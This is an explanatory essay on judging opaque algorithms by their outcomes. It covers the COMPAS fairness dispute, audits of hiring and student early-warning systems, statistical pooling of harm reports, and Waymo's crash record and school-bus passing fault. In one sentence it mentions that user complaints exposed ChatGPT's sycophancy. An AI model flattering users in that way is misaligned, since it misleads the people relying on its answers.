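Even when an algorithm's errors are known, stakeholders can disagree about whether people should tolerate them. The same triage system can be acceptable to an administrator but not to a patient. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore include an s for stakeholders in MARA(s), and write MARA(s₁) ≠ MARA(s₂) to show that two sets of stakeholders can reach different answers about whether a problem suits a black box. Any such answer is incomplete unless it identifies the stakeholders consulted.

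### A court chooses among three companies

Rodu and Baiocchi return to their imaginary county court to show how people can object to a black box that has won a contest. They doubt that courts are wise to buy tools that predict reoffending, but some have. Company A's impenetrable algorithm has beaten Company B's secret one and Company C's public linear formula, and the court decides to use it.

Someone chose the data, the task and the measure for that contest, and a different group might have chosen differently. Suppose that in 1,000 old cases A wrongly flags 100 harmless people and misses 80 who reoffend, while C wrongly flags 60 and misses 140. A is more accurate, with 180 errors to C's 200. But if the stakeholders think jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as missing a reoffender, C does better, with a weighted total of 260 to A's 280. Rodu and Baiocchi expect judges, prosecutors,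 politicians and police to have different priorities from a group that includes public defenders, victims' families and prisoner advocates, and victims' families and prisoner advocates may also disagree with each other.

Stakeholders can also object to relying on a contest at all, whatever the measure. Rodu and Baiocchi suggest four questions, one per condition, that people without technical training can put to the winner:

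1. Measurement: if the algorithm is wrong about someone the court sends to prison, how would anyone find out?
2. Adaptability: if a recession or pandemic changes how often people reoffend, could the company retrain the algorithm before conditions change again?
3. Resilience: what does a wrong prediction cost the defendant, and is that cost reasonable from the defendant's point of view?
4. Agnosis: does the court owe a defendant more of a justification than a high score?

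None of these questions can be answered from Company A's contest score. The company might answer the second by showing how quickly it retrained its algorithm after the last recession, but measurement fails for anyone the court jails. Rodu and Baiocchi think public defenders and prisoner advocates would probably find that resilience and agnosis fail as well.

The court then needs model reasoning, so it probably has to disqualify A. B's staff may understand their own algorithm, but the stakeholders would have to trust the staff's claim that it fits the stakeholders' beliefs, because only C has given the stakeholders something to examine.

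That doesn't mean the court should use C. After reading the formula, stakeholders may object to the weight it gives to age or decide that the tool isn't accurate enough to be worth using. In the invented figures, C misses 60 more reoffenders than A, so potential victims also have a claim to be heard.

The framework leaves open who decides who counts as a stakeholder. Rodu and Baiocchi say that this needs a different theory. They do give people who were left out a way to state their complaint, which is that they should have been stakeholders and would have argued that the problem fails a particular condition. The gap is serious because the choice of stakeholders can determine the answer. If one objection is enough for a condition to fail, a court that wants a black box can consult only people who will accept it, and an opponent can block any black box by adding one objector. The court would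 also need someone to speak for future defendants, whom nobody can identify yet.

### COMPAS: one record, two verdicts

People who agree about the outcomes can still disagree about how to measure them. The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to the news organisation ProPublica, COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and its maker, Northpointe, doesn't disclose how it calculates the score.

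ProPublica tested the COMPAS score in 2016 without seeing the formula. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people the county had scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

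| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because, among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the score was fair by another standard: people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. ProPublica's own precision figures, 63% and 59%, are roughly in line with that. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that audits of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions unless someone first specifies what fairness requires.

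ProPublica's data contained a mistake, though correcting it doesn't vindicate Northpointe. The reporters dropped people scored too recently for a full two years of follow-up, but kept those who had already reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that correcting this lowers the overall reoffence rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate includes only people who didn't reoffend, so extra reoffenders can't change it. But precision falls from 61% to about 52% if the overall false positive and false negative rates stay the same.

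Northpointe's score also does poorly by the company's own standard when men are compared with women. In the top risk category, 61% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

### Why the two measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that explains the dispute:

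FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In the formula, p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders for every non-reoffender, and 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders that the algorithm flags. For every reoffender it flags, the algorithm also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders. Multiplying the three terms gives the share of non-reoffenders that the algorithm flags, which is the false positive rate.

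Suppose an algorithm has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 50% of people reoffend, and in the second 40% do.

| | 50% reoffend | 40% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 160 |
| All harmless people | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

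The 13-point gap results from the different reoffence rates, even though a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. Different reoffence rates also account for much of the gap in Broward County. If the labels had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would still be only 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

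A court could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but precision would then differ between the groups. If the algorithm's false positive and false negative rates were both 40% in the second group, it would flag 240 people who reoffend and 240 people who do not. A high-risk label would then be right 50% of the time in that group and 60% in the other.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, and some people labelled high risk don't reoffend, then precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate can't all be equal across the groups. So ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about their figures, and Northpointe couldn't have met both standards with better software unless everyone it labelled high risk went on to reoffend.

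The identity doesn't show which measure should count. Defendants who won't reoffend have reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is their chance of being mislabelled. A judge reading the label wants to know how often it is right, which is its precision. The identity also takes reoffence rates as given, although they are based on arrests and so partly reflect policing.

The argument about fairness also drew attention away from how weak the score was. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked the risks of a random pair of defendants 64% of the time. Northpointe's own study put the figure at 68% and said that 70% typically indicates satisfactory accuracy. Northpointe objected that ProPublica's figure was lower because it included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its method accounts for the length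 of follow-up.

### Records that outsiders can use

ProPublica could challenge a secret formula because it had each defendant's score, race and later arrests. To compare error rates, it also needed to know how many defendants in each group didn't reoffend. The score wrongly flagged 805 of 1,795 such Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 such white defendants. Florida's strong open-records laws made the work possible, but most private lenders and employers have no comparable duty to release their records.

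Outsiders usually see much less than the people who run an algorithm. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams can examine everything, regulators and hired auditors see part of the system or sometimes all of it, and researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. People who judge an algorithm by its outcomes need records of what happened more than they need the program, but to learn why it went wrong, they need the program or someone who can examine it.

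Some laws now require companies to publish individual decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large online platforms to give a reason for each decision to remove or restrict content, and a public database collects these statements. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool that tracks such records and raises an alarm when a chosen difference between groups becomes too large. They used it on the Google Play Store's decisions from December 2025. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends.

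That difference may be worth investigating, but the database doesn't record whether the decisions were right, so it can't show whether German speakers got better or worse moderation.

### An audit of a public employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, had more detailed records but also lacked important outcomes. Its analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022, following them through seven stages from the employer's job description to the final decision.

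Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An audit of only these figures would have missed the problem that appeared in the shortlisting rates for different kinds of job.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
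| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

In the United States, a ratio below 0.80 is a common benchmark for adverse impact, though Spanish and EU law set no such figure. By that benchmark, women did worse for mid-salary and full-time jobs. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell by half. An auditor using only the 2017 data would probably have disagreed with one using only the 2022 data.

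The auditor couldn't determine who or what caused these gaps. The data didn't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so nobody can tell whether the agency passed over women who were as suitable as the men it chose. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching method. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of when they did so, or of which candidates a search left out. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but didn't appear in the data. Analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

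Barcelona Activa also doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions after it sends a shortlist, so even the reassuring figure on hiring comes from incomplete records. Nobody recorded how the people hired performed or could observe how the rejected candidates would have done. The audit therefore compares how often the agency selected people from each group, but can't measure how often it selected the wrong people.

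Regulators could require better records, but rules that cover only the software would miss most of these stages. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers there that found only 5% had posted an audit report.

### Adjusting scores from a system nobody can open

An organisation that finds unequal errors in a vendor's algorithm may be able to change only how it uses the scores. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested what a college could achieve by doing this. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which students won't finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help.

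The researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's system at the Ontario college they studied, so they built a substitute from its records of 168,550 students. They treated the substitute as a black box, trying six published ways of making its predictions fairer without inspecting or retraining it. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

Before any adjustment, the model wrongly predicted success for 56% of the international students who went on to struggle, compared with 44% of the domestic students who did. Advisers contact only the students the system flags, so they would have missed these students. One method, intended to correct bias against a disadvantaged group, raised the figure for international students to 77%. In their version of the method, the researchers assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the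 smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often, so the correction made it miss even more of those who needed help.

Another method was designed to make the model equally good at recognising successful men and successful women. It nearly closed that gap by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women the model missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. A third method gave each group nearly the same rate of predicted success, but flagged about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that 15 advisers with 3,000 new students would then each have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The remaining methods mostly changed little.

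McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the prediction errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The study illustrates this well but is weaker evidence that vendor control is to blame. The researchers didn't test what the college could have done with full access to the model, and some failures came from their own adaptations of the methods. When they changed one method to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success, the gap in that rate between domestic and international students fell from 16 points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students the method missed rose from 44% to 50%.

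The researchers acknowledge that the substitute may also make different errors from the vendor's system. The college can learn from the study that, before adopting an adjustment, it should check which students the change would add to or remove from the advisers' lists.

### Pooling reports from the people affected

A person harmed by an algorithm can usually point to only their own case. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine many such reports into a statistical test. An organisation collects reports about one system, such as a bank's loan algorithm, and asks whether any group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the people eligible to make them.

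Let μ⁰ be a group's share of everyone who applied for a loan, and μ its share of the reports. The test looks for groups where

μ > βμ⁰

The organisation chooses β. If β = 2, a group that makes up 8% of applicants would need to account for more than 16% of reports.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an organisation that keeps checking them will eventually see a suspicious pattern by chance unless its test allows for repeated checks. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from the group. In the example, with the largest bet the method allows, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.84, and every other report multiplies it by 0.84. If the group accounts for 16% of reports, the bet is fair, since 0.16 × 1.84 + 0.84 × 0.84 = 1. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching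 $290.

An organisation that tests 29 groups this way, and raises an alarm whenever a bet reaches $290, has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the group actually accounts for 40% of reports, the bet typically reaches $290 after about 41 reports. The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on a known side effect of Covid-19 vaccines, an increased risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) in young men. They replayed the myocarditis reports in a US government database in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May.

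These dates make the tests look a little better than they are, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to multiply the shares for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine. Still, the tests needed few reports, and Dai and colleagues think the tests might have confirmed the pattern with less data than scientists used at the time.

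The second trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders. Harm meant being refused a mortgage despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated three reporting patterns. The table shows the betting test's averages over 100 runs. The risk figures compare the first group the test identified with the average applicant.

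| Who was most likely to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Actual risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 | 1.89 times |
| People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

With a stricter β, the test identified groups that faced more harm, but it needed many more reports. The test also raised alarms sooner when most reports came from people whose refusals didn't count as harm. A faster, approximate test did badly under that reporting pattern. With β = 1.6, the first groups it identified had an average risk only 1.05 times that of other applicants.

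The main weakness of judging an algorithm by reports from the people it affects is that some groups report more readily than others. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10% of its 2,000 immigrant applicants and 10% of its 8,000 other applicants. A charity helps immigrants complain, so half of the wrongly refused immigrants send a report, compared with a fifth of the other applicants who were wrongly refused. Immigrants then account for 100 of the 260 reports, or 38%, although they make up only 20% of applicants and the lender wrongly refused both groups at the same rate.

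The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 20% of immigrants, twice the rate for other applicants, but only 10% of the wrongly refused immigrants report it, compared with 30% of the others. Immigrants then account for 40 of 280 reports, or 14%, and appear to have fewer problems. Collecting more reports wouldn't correct either error.

Dai and colleagues deal with this by asking how uneven the reporting could be. If a group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the population as a whole, then its risk is at least β/b times the average. A group that passes the test at β = 1.75 and over-reports by no more than 25% therefore has at least 1.4 times the average risk. The organisation can't estimate b from the reports alone, so it has to use another source or defend an assumption. The bound also doesn't protect groups that under-report. People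 may not report anything if they don't know that an algorithm decided their case or never received notice of the decision.

Compulsory reporting can make reports less uneven, and US regulators have tried it for crashes involving driverless cars. For most AI systems, there is nowhere suitable to send a report. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no public system in mainstream use that pools such reports about AI. They note that complaints on social media helped expose ChatGPT's sycophancy because the problem affected many users and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects a few hundred loan applicants is unlikely to spread that way.

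They suggest that the developer, an organisation using the system, or an independent body could collect the reports. An independent body would have less reason to ignore bad news. But to work out whether a group was over-represented among the complaints, it would need to know who had applied, and the lender might be the only one with that information.

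## Driverless cars: a public dispute over crash records

People judging driverless cars in the United States have better records to work with than a lender's applicants do. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars have travelled with nobody in the driver's seat. Outsiders can't inspect the software that controls those cars, so they argue about its results.

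### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2013 US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Kalra and Paddock used the calculation behind the rule of three, with miles in place of patients. If F = 0.0000000109 is the human death rate per mile, a fleet must drive n miles without a death, where

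(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that gets that far has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the human one.

The calculation gives the minimum distance that could be enough, and a safe fleet could easily fail the test. A fleet with a fifth of human drivers' death rate would have about a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After a death, the fleet would have to drive further to support the same conclusion.

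| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At each of these distances, a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of so few deaths.

If driverless cars are only a little safer than people, the distances become impractical. Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the same 95% confidence, the fleet must drive

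n = λ [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

Showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the cars' safety by test-driving before selling them. They also warned that the death rate for human drivers changes. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to show that driverless cars were as safe.

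Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers, who cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be used to answer the RAND question directly. They show that its cars were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, regardless of who was at fault, which is 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance.

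The Poisson interval for three observed events runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has obtained the police report, so the count may rise. With six more crashes, the reduction would still be 84%.

The evidence is much thinner for individual cities. The numbers of crashes in this table follow from the rates that Waymo publishes.

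| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 |

Waymo can report a 100% reduction in crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a 15% chance of recording none. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on whether the human rate for that city is right.

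The figures for less serious crashes are firmer. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with 1,024 expected, a reduction of 82%. They were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%, perhaps because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### Building the human benchmark

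The figure of 58 is an estimate, because nobody can observe what human drivers would have done on Waymo's trips. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and official figures for miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

The benchmark for human drivers counts each vehicle in a crash, because a company's record counts each of its own cars that crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first rate would make them look nearly twice as bad as they are.

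The researchers then adjust for where in each city the cars go. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average across the city is therefore 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 25% lower than human drivers' would be with the same split between downtown and the suburbs, though it is 7% higher than their citywide average.

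Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for these crashes, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes its reduction in those look slightly smaller.

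The researchers still can't match the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages, and crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this by saying it wants to measure its cars' effect on the roads as they are, but a pedestrian might reasonably ask for a comparison with sober drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. If removing drunk drivers lowered the expected number of serious crashes by the same percentage, from 58 to 34, Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

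Waymo designed the test of its own product, which gives it a reason to choose favourable methods. But it has published those methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download its mileage and the identifying number of each crash, so others can check the count or build a different benchmark.

### The insurers' count

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, used the crash reports that companies have had to send NHTSA since 2021 under the Standing General Order. The rule covers crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first companies had to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Since June 2025 the thresholds have been closer to those for police reports.

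Waymo had dealt with unreported crashes by raising the human figure. Teoh and colleagues instead lowered the companies' figures. They removed duplicates from 1,692 reports covering July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They excluded those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving the company's car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles of driving.

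This works out at 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin.

The Austin figure comes from only two crashes, so its Poisson interval ranges from almost 90% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. San Francisco had 25 crashes, and its interval ranges from roughly 4% to 58% fewer.

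The 68% and 95% reductions measure different outcomes over different periods, so they do not contradict each other. The institute's figure includes minor collisions, many of which another driver caused. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

They do disagree about San Francisco. The table compares their estimates of how many injury crashes human drivers have per million miles.

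| City | IIHS | Waymo | Waymo, before correcting for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Without the correction, the two estimates agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is more than three times as high. The institute averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its taxis use most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle if its cars spend their time in the busiest districts, but its result depends on the company's model of how risk varies from street to street.

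The institute's 35% may also be too low because police in the San Francisco area may record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. In the institute's data, San Francisco drivers had about 1.1 crashes without a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.3 in Phoenix. For injury crashes, which people are more likely to report, the institute's figures show a 76% reduction for Waymo in San Francisco.

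Teoh and colleagues add that nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. They also say that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe.

Their main complaint is about the reporting rules, which require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a rival that stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the institute to count, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was high or low for the distance its cars drove. The institute wants every company to report its miles each month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. It also wants clearer crash reports, because its researchers can't keep reading every description by hand as fleets grow.

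### Passing school buses

In autumn 2025, while this record was accumulating, Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

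In September, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason.

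The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own videos. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed illegally, School Transportation News reports. By mid-November, it had found 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year. In one, a student was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district's bus drivers hadn't reported any of the violations, its assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for four hours each morning and four each afternoon. Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

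Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed in October that such events were becoming more frequent, and traced the cause. The company decided on 30 October to send out a software fix, and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

Early signs suggested that the fix might not be enough. The district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). These incidents are weak evidence because some cars didn't get the fix until the 17th. The recall report also links only 12 citations to the fault, while the district had 19 incidents on film, so there may have been other causes.

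NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. The November fix couldn't have prevented that mistake, since a person made it. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

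On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The query was still open in mid-November and could lead to a further recall.

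These incidents show that the problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period after the fix. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 40 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. Without the dates and the total number of incidents, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

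### Why the crash record couldn't show the fault

None of the violations that Waymo linked to the fault caused a collision, so they added nothing to its crash figures. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and Waymo told NHTSA the same day. The reporting rules covered that crash, but they did not require Waymo to report a car that drove past a stopped bus without touching anyone.

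The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. Twenty-four illegal passes without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about 12% per pass, by the rule of three. If a car had seriously injured a child, Waymo's headline figure would barely have changed, because four serious crashes against 58 is still a 93% reduction.

A total built up over years also combines many versions of the software. Every new release starts with no record on the road, and the August release introduced a fault that earlier versions didn't have. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a release is ready, and later checks that process against crash data. Waymo used this process to approve the August release, which didn't reliably wait for school buses.

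People found the fault by looking at the cars' behaviour rather than at crashes. Waymo's monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, and a television station showed one the same month. The most useful evidence came from bus cameras that the school district had installed to catch human drivers, and a district without them might never have known about the fault.

Waymo has replied by citing its overall record, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers did. That figure is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it has little bearing on whether they stop for school buses, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous in one situation.

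The company's second reply, in December 2025, was more relevant. It said the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could well be true, since people often pass stopped buses too, and five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident. But checking the claim requires knowing how many times Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its count in December 2025, but no published figure lets outsiders compare the two.

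Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo has also said it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

Even an equal rate of violations might not satisfy the school district. Its assistant police chief told the Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket corrects one human driver, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault can recur across the fleet until the company changes the software. A successful change can then correct every car within days.

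### Four conditions for the company and a pedestrian

Whether a black box is suitable for driving depends on who is asking, as it did with the administrator and the patient. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Condition | Waymo | A pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Met | Partly met |
| Adaptability | Partly met | Partly met |
| Resilience | Mostly met | Not met |
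| Agnosis | Met | Not met around school buses |

Waymo can measure nearly everything its cars do, because the cars record their surroundings and the company knows every mile they drive. A pedestrian can look up the crashes, but can see the mileage only if the company chooses to publish it, and usually can't find out about near misses. Without the mileage, a pedestrian couldn't calculate how often the cars crash per mile.

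Both partly meet the adaptability criterion. Roads and bus signals change slowly, so a lesson learned in October is still useful in January. Waymo installed its fix on the whole fleet eight weeks after the first incident it knew of, but its cars were still passing school buses in Austin two months later.

Waymo is financially resilient because Alphabet can afford to compensate victims, but a single crash can still end a driverless-car programme. Teoh and colleagues say that this happened to Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and to Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Waymo can also reduce its risk by limiting where its cars drive while it works on a fault. It did this in 2026 after finding that its cars might enter flooded roads or closed construction zones on freeways, but it had refused to do so around Austin's schools.

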